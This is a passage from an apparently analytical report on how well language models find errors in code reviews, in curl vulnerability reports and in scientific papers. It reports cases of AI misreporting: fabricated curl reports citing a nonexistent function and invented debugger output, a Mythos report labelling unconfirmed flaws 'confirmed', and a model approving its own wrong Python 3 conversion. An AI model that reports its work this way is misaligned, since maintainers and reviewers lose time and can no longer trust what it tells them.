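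This method can also fail a reasonable comment, because the score partly measures agreement with one person's preferred solution. In another pull request, a new field limited text to 200 characters. The human reviewer wanted a field type with no limit, because someone might enter three 60-character column names. Claude Code also objected to the limit, but suggested raising it to 400 or documenting it. The test required the unlimited type, so Claude's comment failed. Zhang and colleagues consider Claude's fix trivial, but the human reviewer's example comes to 180 characters and would have fitted within the original limit.

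### Why OpenAI gave up some recall

OpenAI's reviewer, which is part of Codex, deliberately misses some bugs that it could report. Trębacz and colleagues explain the choice with a formula for the value of showing someone a comment. If p is the probability that the comment is correct, the value is

p·S − V − (1 − p)·F,

where S is what a correct comment saves, V is the cost of checking it and F is the further damage from a false alarm. The comment is worth posting when

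p > (V + F) / (S + F).

Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another five. A bug that would take an hour to fix later is worth reporting if the model assigns at least a 23% probability that it is real. For a bug that would take ten hours to fix, 2.5% is enough. But a comment that saves only five minutes isn't worth posting even if it is certainly correct, because checking it takes longer. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of pointing out a typo in a code comment in someone's personal research notebook.

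The right level of precision therefore depends on the code. A team maintaining a payment system might accept many false alarms to catch one serious bug, while someone writing a throwaway script would not. OpenAI lets users adjust the reviewer with written instructions, from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to reporting as many findings as possible. However, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can make a model more likely to criticise correct code. Other models are too cautious by default. In *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which tested reviews over several rounds of changes, Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 reported so little that their recall was consistently low.

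In OpenAI's own evaluation, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole repository and run code. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further. Experienced engineers judged the comments, but Trębacz said in a talk that even they found it very hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct. She had dismissed comments on her own code and discovered only after an hour's work that Codex was right. Even a correct report took a lot of work to confirm, although checking a reported bug is supposed to be much easier than finding one. Hurried raters would have counted such a report as a false alarm.

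### What it means when an author acts on a comment

Companies often count how many review comments the code's author acts on, which avoids having to judge each comment. OpenAI reports that authors changed their code after 52.7% of its reviewer's comments. Independent researchers have used other measures. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments in 341 Python projects on GitHub and counted those marked as resolved. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to compare comments with later edits and decide whether the code's author had dealt with the problem.

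| Reviewer | What counted as success | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI's figure) | Author changed the code | 52.7% |
| Codex (Cynthia and colleagues) | Someone marked it resolved | 54.8% |
| Cursor (Cynthia and colleagues) | Someone marked it resolved | 67.2% |
| Copilot (Cynthia and colleagues) | Someone marked it resolved | 72.9% |
| Four older AI tools (Sun and colleagues) | Later edits dealt with it | 0.9% to 19.2% |
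| People (Sun and colleagues) | Later edits dealt with it | 60.0% |

The gap between Copilot and the older tools probably exaggerates how much automated reviewers have improved. Sun and colleagues used a stricter measure, and the most popular of their tools commented on whole files instead of particular lines. About 40% of that tool's comments contained no specific suggestion for the author to act on. The human figure also reflects more than the quality of the comments, since a human reviewer can often refuse to approve a change until the author responds.

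A developer can mark a review comment as resolved without fixing the problem. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer notices that a function accepts a quantity of −3, although it should accept only positive ones. The developer first reformats the line, which makes the comment look outdated but doesn't fix the bug. After a second edit, the function rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A third edit fixes the bug, and a fourth, in a different function, reintroduces it.

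Alenezi also simulated the histories of 441 such problems. A rule that treated a change to the commented line as a repair wrongly classified the problem as resolved in 73% of the cases where it was still present. The programs were small and artificial, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens on GitHub, but it shows why counting edited lines can't replace checking the code.

Even an edit that does what a comment asked may be weak evidence that the comment was right. Cynthia and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a comment was resolved was whether it included replacement code, which the pull request's author can apply directly on GitHub. An author might accept such a suggestion because it is harmless and arguing would take longer. At OpenAI, authors often used Codex to make the change, so agreeing with the reviewer took little effort.

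The opposite mistake is also common. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of comments that nobody had marked as resolved. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment, often replying "Fixed" or "Done". In 112, the developer explained that the code was intentional, and in 67, the developer explained that the comment was wrong. In another 12, the model had missed an existing fix, such as a check four lines above the line it flagged.

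These discussions are a small and unusual sample. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments received any reply, so there is no record of whether developers disagreed with the other 93%, agreed but had no time, or never read them. OpenAI's figure of over 80% positive reactions is similarly limited because it includes only people who chose to react.

Company studies also use different measures, and the same tool could get quite different scores under them. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) lists studies that count edits, closed comments, or comments that a human reviewer forwarded to the author. It cites an estimated resolution rate near 40% for AutoCommenter, a Google tool that checks code against the company's written guidelines.

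### Tests with known defects

An acceptance rate also leaves out every bug that the reviewer failed to mention. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured these omissions using bugs that projects had later fixed. For each fix, they traced the repaired lines to the pull request that had last changed them, and gave that pull request to the review models. The main test had 174 cases after they removed bugs that a model judged impossible to detect from the code and bugs they couldn't trace to a single pull request.

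The best systems found about a third of the known bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found only 8.1%, although the judges considered 78.0% of its comments useful. They counted stylistic improvements and other suggestions unrelated to the known bug as useful. A team that judged a reviewer only by its comments could therefore think highly of it even if it missed most bugs.

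Recall of one-third is better than it sounds, because people had missed every bug in the test during whatever review the project carried out at the time. The tracing method may have made the score too low, since the last pull request to change a line isn't always the one that introduced the bug. On the other hand, the fixes are public, and a model may have seen some of them in training. The best agent in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* caught nearly two-thirds of the bugs that had got past review, so recall evidently varies widely with the bugs and reviewer chosen.

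The stronger models found a larger share of high-severity bugs than of medium-severity ones. When GPT-5.2 criticised and revised its own review, it found 45.8% of the high-severity bugs and 27.0% of the medium ones. This procedure raised recall for all four models tested, and also raised the share of useful comments. In *SWR-Bench*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) similarly raised the F1 score by up to 43.67% by combining several reviews of the same pull request.

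The usefulness figures are less reliable than the recall figures. Three models judged the comments. They mostly agreed on which reviewers were better but disagreed on how many comments were useful. When three developers rated 60 of the comments, one of the model judges agreed with the majority on 71.7%, and the developers often disagreed with one another. Every pull request in the test also contained a known bug, so the test doesn't measure how often a reviewer would object to a sound change.

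Zhang and colleagues tested four tools, including Codex, Claude Code and Devin, on problems that human reviewers had noticed. Together, the tools identified only about 40% of them. The tools often commented on different aspects of the code from the human reviewers, and finding a real bug that the human had overlooked did not count towards their score. The result suggests that a model and a person would catch more together than either would alone, provided the person still reads the code.

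### What happens to human reviewers

That condition may not hold. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) looked at who had left reviews on pull requests in projects that received them from both people and AI agents:

| Author of the pull request | Reviewed by AI only | By AI and people | By people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 57.6% | 34.3% | 8.1% |
| Person | 52.9% | 21.9% | 25.2% |

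The figures cover only pull requests with a recorded review, and a person may have read the code without leaving a comment. Some teams also seem to choose carefully which changes to merge without review. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), projects that sometimes skipped review did so for 69% of agent-written changes to tests but only 25% of agent-written bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rate was between 8% and 14% whatever the type.

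Skipping human review because a model found nothing is risky. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pull requests contain a serious bug, and the model catches a third of them with no false alarms. It then comments on 67 pull requests and leaves 933 without a comment, of which 133 still have a serious bug. A pull request without a comment therefore has about a 14% chance of containing a serious bug, compared with 20% before the model's review.

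Suppose people reviewing alone would catch half of the bugs, and their misses are unrelated to the model's. People alone would miss 100 bugs, and people and the model together would miss 67. If people stopped reading the pull requests that the model didn't comment on, 133 bugs would get through, more than before the team adopted the tool. Trębacz said some people at OpenAI had already begun to treat a clean review as a sign that code was safe. OpenAI also says fewer merged changes now need bug fixes, but gives no figures.

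Models don't necessarily reduce the work for people who still review code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. At the company studied in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers dealt with 73.8% of the model's comments, but one complained that each fix prompted a new review and that the later reviews were often redundant. Even so, developers can like the help. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) found that developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred to receive the model's review at the start instead of asking it questions as they went, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

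Better outcomes from automated review are harder to establish. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged 45.2% of agent-written pull requests that only bots had reviewed, compared with 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. Chowdhury and colleagues partly blame noisy comments, because most of the abandoned pull requests they examined had few comments about important problems. But they did not examine the comments on merged requests, which might have been just as noisy. People may also have chosen to review the changes they already wanted and ignored the rest.

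### When the same model writes and reviews

A reviewer could share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. This is a risk for OpenAI's Codex, which both writes and reviews code. Its reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective. These percentages are weak evidence for that, because a bug that both the writer and the reviewer miss produces no comment, so neither percentage counts it.

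They also tested the reviewer on known bugs in OpenAI's code. It found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex-written code than in human-written code, and its performance on Codex-written code fell faster when it had less time to reason. An earlier review model had flagged the known bugs in its comments, and people had confirmed them. The test therefore excluded bugs that both reviewers miss, so the true gap might be larger. Alternatively, the gap might exist only because Codex's bugs are harder for anyone to find.

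*Articulate but Wrong* (2026) shows how a false belief can both cause an error in code and keep the reviewer from noticing it. Models converted programs from Python 2 to Python 3 and then checked whether the new versions behaved the same way as the originals. The expression `7 / 2` gives 3 in Python 2 but 3.5 in Python 3. One model left the division unchanged and then approved its work on the grounds that division behaves the same in both versions.

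That model approved all the behaviour-changing errors it had made, while the model that made the most errors caught all of its own. Across all the models, self-review caught about 68% of these errors. Lack of knowledge can't explain all the failures, because several models correctly described the difference between the two versions and then wrote that the program's behaviour had not changed.

Evidence that it helps to use a different model as the reviewer is thin. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. GPT-5.4 did not score significantly better than Claude did in a fresh session, but the two found partly different errors. One review by each found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews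 by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Song also reports that the records of Claude's reviews lack the raw output, and he excluded one run whose origin he couldn't confirm.

Planted errors are also a poor way to look for shared blind spots, because they may not be mistakes Claude would make. A better experiment would collect natural bugs from two models and have each model review both sets. If each model missed more of its own bugs than the other model did, a harder set or a weaker reviewer could not explain the result.

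## The curl project and AI-written vulnerability reports

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, receive reports from strangers who have used a language model to search the code for security flaws. One such project is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and servers contain curl or its library, libcurl, and its developers estimate that it has about thirty billion installations.

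Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, has described these reports in blog posts, talks and weekly emails. The project aims to publish every report after handling it, including the wrong ones, so outsiders can check his account. But his figures depend on the curl team's judgments of criticism of its own code.

Reporters have normally submitted their claims privately, so that attackers can't use a flaw before a fix is ready. Members of curl's seven-person security team then decide whether the claim describes an ordinary bug or a vulnerability, a fault that an attacker could use to harm curl's users. They grade a vulnerability's severity as low, medium, high or critical, fix it, and publish an advisory with a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a known security flaw.

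### Fabricated reports

Some of the reports described flaws that a model had made up. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, discusses one that attributed the flaw to a nonexistent function. Its evidence was a crash that does not happen and the output of a debugging session that never took place.

Other false reports started from real code. The C function strcpy copies text without checking that it fits in the space provided, so a call to it is safe only if earlier code has checked the length. Stenberg found that these calls attracted made-up vulnerability claims. The team eventually replaced strcpy with a function that does the check itself, mainly so that later edits couldn't separate the check from the copy. He expected false reports about something else to follow.

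Rejecting a false report took a lot of work. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, wrote that each report took three or four people half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Eight reports had arrived in the previous week, and some team members might have only three hours a week for curl.

The team had confirmed more than 15% of reports as vulnerabilities in previous years, but according to Stenberg the share fell below 5% in 2025. AI may not explain the whole fall, because people had always sent curl many invalid reports. In *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in*, Stenberg counted 520 reports. The team had confirmed 78 as vulnerabilities, classed 104 as ordinary bugs and marked 11 as "AI slop", a common name for careless AI output. The other 327, or 63% of the total, were invalid for other reasons.

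The reports that the team recognised as AI slop also explain little of the fall in the share of genuine reports. In the first half of 2025, about 20% of submissions were recognised as slop and about 5% were genuine. Excluding the slop would have raised the genuine share to only about 6%. Stenberg wrote that bad reports apparently written by people had become more common too, though he suspected that AI had produced many of those. The number of reports was also small. At about two a week, 5% is about three vulnerabilities in half a year, compared with eight at the old rate.

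In May 2025, Stenberg began asking people who reported vulnerabilities whether they had used AI, and said he would immediately ban anyone who submitted slop. He added that curl had yet to receive a single valid report made with AI help (quoted in Willison, 2025). But by May 2026, AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more of those bugs were vulnerabilities.

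### The end of the bug bounty

In 2019, curl started a bug bounty that paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each on average. If a reporter can have a model write a report and submit it for $10 worth of effort, the report is worth sending even with a 1% chance of earning the average reward. A hundred such reports would give curl one real vulnerability on average, and by Stenberg's estimate would take the team between 150 and 1,200 hours to assess.

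Under OpenAI's rule, its code reviewer posts a comment only if the expected benefit outweighs the reader's time. A person hoping for a bounty has no similar reason to consider the reader's time. HackerOne, the site where curl received reports, lowered the reputation of people who submitted invalid ones, but they could open new accounts. Stenberg considered charging a fee that curl would refund for proper reports, but thought it too hostile for an open project.

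The curl project stopped its bug bounty at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes a notice in which the project blames bounties for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

At the same time, curl moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Reports fell substantially, but Stenberg couldn't tell whether this was because the rewards had ended or because of the move. GitHub lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish invalid reports and mark them as invalid. The project returned to HackerOne on March 1, without the rewards.

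### More reports, and better ones

The reports soon returned in larger numbers, but in early April Stenberg said that many of them were really good and that he was spending hours a day on them (quoted in Willison, 2026). In *High-Quality Chaos*, a post from later that month, he put the share of reports that were confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%, as high as before the slop or slightly higher.

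| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Years before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | Above 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| April 2026 | About 8 a week | 15% to 16% |
| Late May 2026 | More than 7 a week | Not given |
| Several days in October 2026 | About 10 a day | Not given |

The April rate was an average of one report every 20 hours, according to Stenberg's weekly email, *Daniel's week*, of April 18, 2026. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the May rate at four to five times the 2024 rate and double the rate for 2025 as a whole.

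By these figures, reports of real vulnerabilities rose from about one every ten weeks in early 2025 to more than one a week in April 2026. Although precision tripled, reports that were not vulnerabilities also rose, from about two a week to seven.

Many of the seven were useful because they described ordinary bugs. Stenberg later said that about 43% of reports did so for most of 2026. Confirmed vulnerabilities bring the total to nearly 60%, so around four in ten reports identified neither a bug nor a vulnerability. He still describes the reports as typically accurate, which is possible if many of the rest correctly described something curl does on purpose or repeated an earlier report, but he doesn't give a breakdown.

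In May, curl received a report produced with Mythos, a model that Anthropic had initially withheld from the public because of its skill at finding security flaws. The report described five vulnerabilities as "confirmed", although nobody on the curl team had confirmed them. After several hours of work, the team agreed that one was a vulnerability and graded its severity low. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were limitations that curl's documentation already mentions. The report also listed about twenty problems as ordinary bugs, and Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, found barely any false alarms among them.

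In June, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits finished a week of examining curl, working with OpenAI and presumably using its models. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of June 12, 2026 reports that the resulting list had 22 issues of varying severity. The curl team treated one as a vulnerability. The rest were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false alarms.

### Deciding when a bug is a vulnerability

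The distinction depends on how people use the software, which often can't be seen in the code. Stenberg describes reports in which a model found a strange sequence or combination of libcurl's options that makes the library misbehave, but that no application is likely to use. In other cases the fault occurs every time, so a programmer who used the combination would notice it immediately and choose another. Fixing the code may still be worthwhile, but an urgent security warning would protect nobody.

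People also find this judgement difficult. One Friday in April, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability, then decided it was a bug. Errors in severity are mainly overstatements, though. When people asked whether reporters might mistake a serious flaw for a minor one, Stenberg replied that reporters almost never understate a problem.

### Handling minor reports in public

The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 so its members could rest, but the volume soon became a problem again. The September 2 release fixed nine vulnerabilities in curl and libcurl, and Stenberg announced 22 for the October 14 release. Later in October, about ten new reports a day arrived over a weekend and the following days. According to *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026, this led the team to change its procedure.

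From October 26, curl asked people to report low- or medium-severity flaws as public GitHub issues. Only high and critical ones would stay private. Over the previous few years, the team had quickly judged more than 90% of submissions to be below high severity.

A maintainer first labels a new report as awaiting assessment. Anyone can then comment on whether the claim is right and how much it matters, and the team replaces the label with "none", "low" or "medium". An outsider who disagrees can ask the team to reconsider. People can also inspect a proposed fix before its release. In the past, researchers used AI to look for similar mistakes or gaps in curl's fixes, but only after curl had released and announced them.

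Stenberg acknowledged that handling reports in public doesn't reduce the work each one requires, but he hoped more people would share it. Public handling also lets attackers learn about minor flaws before users have a fix.

The curl team had discussed ignoring low-severity flaws. But the CVE system has an appeals process, so if curl refused to issue a CVE number for a real vulnerability, another organisation could issue one. That process also limits how far an overworked team can reduce its workload by reclassifying vulnerabilities as bugs.

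### Forty-five claims from one scan

The new procedure got a large test in November from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects for security problems. A curl maintainer had enrolled the project in late October. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that early on November 5, the team received an automated email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities, of which the scanner rated one medium and 44 low. Each finding came with its own report and a reproducer, a program or script meant to trigger the fault. Many also included a suggested fix.

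Stenberg posted the findings on GitHub over several days to spread out the work. By November 18, the team had reached an initial verdict on all of them:

| The curl team's verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner's accuracy depends on what counts as a correct finding. It claimed 45 vulnerabilities, and the team agreed with 5, so its precision was 11%. That falls to 9% if the severity also has to be right, because the team lowered the one medium rating to low. But 41 of the findings identified something that needed fixing, and counting all of those as correct raises the precision to 91%.

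A programmer who wants to improve curl can reasonably start work on any of the findings, since nine in ten are real faults. The 11% figure matters more to a company that has to respond to every published vulnerability. If curl had accepted the scanner's labels, it would have published 45 security advisories, and other organisations would have investigated 40 dangers that the curl team did not think existed.

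The 11% also reflects a change in standards, because the curl team had raised the requirements for a low-severity vulnerability and now treated more far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs. If the team had classed just two of the 36 bugs as vulnerabilities, as it might have earlier in the year, the share would have been 7 out of 45, or 15.6%, the same as in April. The scan is therefore poor evidence that AI reports had become less accurate about security. The share of ordinary bugs is harder to explain this way, because 80% is nearly twice the usual 43%. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

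The completely wrong finding described curl's correct behaviour as the flaw and recommended an inferior alternative that would have created the vulnerability the report warned about. Someone who assumed that an unnecessary security fix is at worst a waste of time might have accepted the change.

Most of the other findings had little practical importance. Stenberg noted that AI tools tend to find problems that no user has ever encountered, and he thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if future scans produced equally trivial results. But curl is a demanding test because other tools had already searched it for more than a year and the easier bugs were gone. He expects such a scan to find far more in a project that has never had one.

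The scanner could also find serious flaws. In September, an Anthropic employee had used it to find an error in how curl managed memory. The curl team confirmed the error within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. It rated the error high severity, the first vulnerability it had published at that level since October 2023. The Mythos report in May had stated that its search found no vulnerabilities of this general type, so that search missed the error unless it entered the code after May. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities remain in curl, so these results cannot show what share of them a tool finds.

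### Why the reports improved

Models got better at finding flaws, reporters began to supply working reproducers, and curl stopped paying for reports, all at around the same time. The curl figures can't show how much each change contributed, but they make some explanations less likely.

Ending the rewards may have discouraged people from sending fabricated reports, but it can't explain why curl began to receive more reports of real vulnerabilities than before. Moving to GitHub seems to have mattered less, because the fabricated reports did not come back when curl returned to HackerOne. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that fabricated reports nearly disappeared in the spring of 2026. People from more than twenty other projects told him that they too were receiving more reports of decent quality. These projects probably did not all change their rewards in the same few months, so a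 shared cause such as better tools is more plausible.

Better models are also only part of the explanation. AI tools were already finding real bugs in curl during 2025, while other people were using AI to send fabricated reports. Over roughly the year before October 2026, engineers at the company Aisle used their AI tools to find 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or person had found. Stenberg credits both the tools and the skilled people who worked with them. The results in 2025 probably depended heavily on who was using the model and what they checked before sending a report. By late 2026, every recent report had involved AI to some extent, and fabrications were rare even though many reporters were unknown to the project. This suggests that people need less skill to produce a report of real behaviour with newer tools.

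A reproducer lets a maintainer test a report before studying its argument. If the report claims that curl crashes and the reproducer doesn't crash it, the report has failed that test. A pasted debugger session doesn't provide this protection, as the fabricated report showed. Writing a reproducer used to be one of the harder parts of reporting a vulnerability, but Stenberg says it now takes "a prompt or two".

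But a reproducer shows only that curl behaves in a certain way, not that the behaviour is wrong or that an attacker could benefit from it. The scanner supplied reproducers with its November findings, and the curl project still decided that 40 of the 45 were not vulnerabilities.

Requiring reporters to reproduce a flaw could also lower recall. Language models have an advantage over older analysis tools because they can examine code for computers and configurations that the user can't run. A flaw in such code may be real even if the reporter can't demonstrate it. There are no figures from curl on how many correct findings people withheld because they couldn't reproduce them.

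### The cost of a correct report

Better reports can take longer to process. The team can close a report about a nonexistent function once someone confirms it doesn't exist. For a plausible report, the team has to understand the claim, decide whether it is a vulnerability and assess how serious it is. If they confirm a vulnerability, they also write a fix, work out when the fault entered the code and prepare an advisory. Stenberg estimates that this takes from hours to days per issue, though the fix itself is usually quick.

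The reports are hard to read. Stenberg complains that they run to hundreds of lines and often repeat the same explanation several times, even when the flaw is simple. He asks reporters to begin with a short paragraph in their own words. This also tests the reporter, because someone who can't explain the flaw in a few sentences probably doesn't understand it well enough to report it.

Duplicate reports add to the load, since several people may run similar tools on the same code and find the same fault. A tool's precision doesn't measure this extra work. If ten people each report the same real bug, all ten reports are correct, but the last nine add little.

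*Daniel's week* of April 11, 2026 says that very few reporters contribute a fix or work on one. The OSS Scanner suggested many fixes, and some were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often someone had to work through the long report and write the fix. Nearly two weeks after the email arrived, eleven of the bugs were still open.

During the July pause, maintainers returned to neglected parts of the code, reviewed proposed features and improved the documentation, which gives some idea of the work the reports had displaced. Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He knew of no harm to users but said it was too early to be sure.

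Finding possible flaws can cost far less than checking them. Stenberg's slides include an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours and, by the company's estimate, cost $128,000. The half-hour looks like an assumption rather than a measurement, and it is less time than curl typically spends on a report. The example also omits how many of the findings were real.

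### Other projects

Other projects have also seen a rise in volume. The Linux kernel, Firefox, Python, Django and Wireshark were among those that confirmed the trend in an informal poll Stenberg ran on Mastodon, though projects without the problem had less reason to answer. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software, also paused its payouts in 2026, and Stenberg thought the number of reports had contributed.

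His slides give larger figures for the spring of 2026. Firefox fixed 271 vulnerabilities, Google's Chrome fixed 127 (up from 30), and Apple fixed at least 52 (up from 20). The slides don't give the periods for the earlier figures or the number of flaws that AI found. They also leave out rejected reports, so readers can't tell whether these projects confirm about one report in six, as curl did in April, or whether they distinguish bugs from vulnerabilities as curl does.

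## Searching scientific papers for errors

A maintainer can check a report about curl by running the program, but scientific papers rarely allow such a test. Researchers who measure how well models find errors in papers therefore need another way to establish what the errors are. One 2025 study tested whether models could find errors that authors had admitted, while another from that year had people check whether a model's objections were right.

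### Errors that authors had admitted

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built a test called SPOT from 83 papers in ten fields, dated 2024 or later. They took candidate errors from withdrawal notices on the preprint site arXiv and from PubPeer, a website where readers point out faults in published research. They kept an error only if the paper's authors had acknowledged it and a reader could see it in the paper itself. This left 91 errors, of which 32 led to a retraction and 59 to a correction.

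Each model received the text and figures of a paper and listed every error it could find. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-highest recall, 10.1%, and a precision of 3.1%. Results varied greatly with the type of error. Given four attempts at each paper, o3 found 62.6% of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the 27 duplicated figures (images that authors had reused or manipulated). GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated figures and hardly any of the faulty equations.

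To calculate precision, Son and colleagues treated the list of 91 errors as complete, so a real error that a model noticed but the list lacked counted as a false objection. To defend this strict rule, they had experts examine what o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had said about two withdrawn papers.

In the first, a mathematics paper, both models objected only to the third section, the only part that the real gap did not affect. In the second, on materials science, o3 reported a contradiction between an optimal acid concentration of 0.006 to 0.016 moles per litre and the 0.2 used in the experiments. There was no contradiction, because the lower figures were for the final mixture and 0.2 was the concentration of the acid before mixing. The experts found only one correct objection outside the list. Gemini had pointed out that a surface area given in square centimetres per gram should have been in square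 metres per gram, a 10,000-fold difference.

In these two papers, nearly all the objections outside the list really were false, but two is a small sample from which to judge the other 81.

### Errors that a model reported

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker built on GPT-5 over 2,500 published papers from two AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and the journal TMLR. In a first pass, the model listed objective mistakes such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. In a second pass, it removed objections that looked false and marked mistakes as potentially substantive if they could change a result or mislead a typical reader. The researchers instructed it to ignore novelty, writing quality and choices of experimental design. The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers.

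To measure precision, the researchers examined all 316 objections to 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. They did not ask the people who wrote the papers, who might have been able to explain an apparent mistake. They chose the 60 papers from those with at least one potentially substantive objection, so precision could differ in the rest.

One confirmed mistake was in a theorem about a neural network that turns a graph, a set of points joined by arrows, into a collection of numbers. According to the theorem, two different graphs could never produce the same collection, provided that each function in the network gave different outputs for different inputs. The checker objected that the proof assumed matching collections must come from matching points. A researcher then found a counterexample:

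1. Take two graphs, each with two unconnected points. The points carry the numbers 0 and 2 in the first graph, and 1 and 3 in the second.
2. Let the network swap 0 with 1, and 2 with 3.
3. Pool the numbers from before and after the swap. Both graphs produce 0, 1, 2 and 3.

The theorem itself was therefore false, which is worse than a gap in its proof.

Many of the false objections came from errors in converting the PDF to text. One paper correctly gave a rate of 1/√n, but the conversion lost the root sign and the checker objected to 1/n. In another case, the checker seems to have misunderstood the letter Z because the paper's use of it was unusual, though precisely defined.

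To measure recall, the researchers planted errors in five papers that team members had co-written. They made three altered copies of each paper, with six errors per copy, and the checker found 60.0% of the 90 errors. It found 66.7% of the mathematical errors and 53.8% of the wrong cross-references.

The checker proposed correct fixes for 157 of the 240 confirmed mistakes in this test, or 65%. The paper's abstract gives 75.8% as the share of identified mistakes it can correctly fix, but that figure counts only the 207 mistakes for which it proposed a fix. The checker's objections per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The paper reports this as a rise in mistakes, but few of the objections have been confirmed, so the trend is reliable only if the checker was about equally accurate on old and new papers.

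### Why the figures differ so much

| | Son and colleagues | Bianchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 83 in ten fields | 2,500 on AI (60 used for precision, 5 for recall) |
| Model | o3 (the best of ten) | GPT-5, with a second pass to filter objections |
| Errors used for recall | 91 that authors had acknowledged | 90 planted |
| Recall | 21.1% | 60.0% |
| Precision | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Who confirmed the errors | The papers' authors | The researchers |

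SPOT counts a reported error as false unless the authors have publicly acknowledged it, which probably explains much of the gap in precision. For example, Bianchi and colleagues confirmed a mistake in a paper whose text gives 500 optimisation steps where its table gives 1,000. Under SPOT's rule, this objection would count as false if the mistake had not been acknowledged. If each of the 60 papers had one acknowledged error and the checker had found them all, its precision under that rule would be 60 out of 316, or 19%, instead of 83%.

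The rule can't explain the whole gap, however. The figures for o3 imply that it raised three or four objections per paper. At that rate, a critic that found all 91 errors would have had a precision of about 30%, but o3's was only 6.1%.

The gap in recall has more to do with the errors. The errors in SPOT had got past the authors, and often reviewers and editors too, and more than a quarter of them required comparing images. Many of the planted errors, such as miscalculations and typos in formulas, needed little expertise to spot.

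Newer models also help, though it is unclear how much. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, retested 29 faulty equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single reading, while Google's Paper Assistant Tool found 89.7% using the same model. The tool divides a paper into parts, uses more computation on the harder ones, and merges the objections into one report after checking for invented references.

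The paper's comparison of these results with SPOT's 21.1% exaggerates the progress. The 21.1% covers all 91 errors, including the duplicated figures, and o3 had already found 62.6% of the faulty equations and proofs when given four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues also accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, a more lenient standard than they say SPOT used. Withdrawal notices are public, too, so a newer model may have seen some in training.

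Jayaram and colleagues infer that arXiv would have caught more than half of these errors by running a single automated review of every submission. That assumes each paper's authors would have picked out the right objection and believed it. The retest gives no precision figure, so we don't know how many false objections they would have had to read first.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information and left no flawed text to object to. He did not measure false objections, so combining the systems may also produce a much longer list to check.

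### Feedback for authors at STOC 2026

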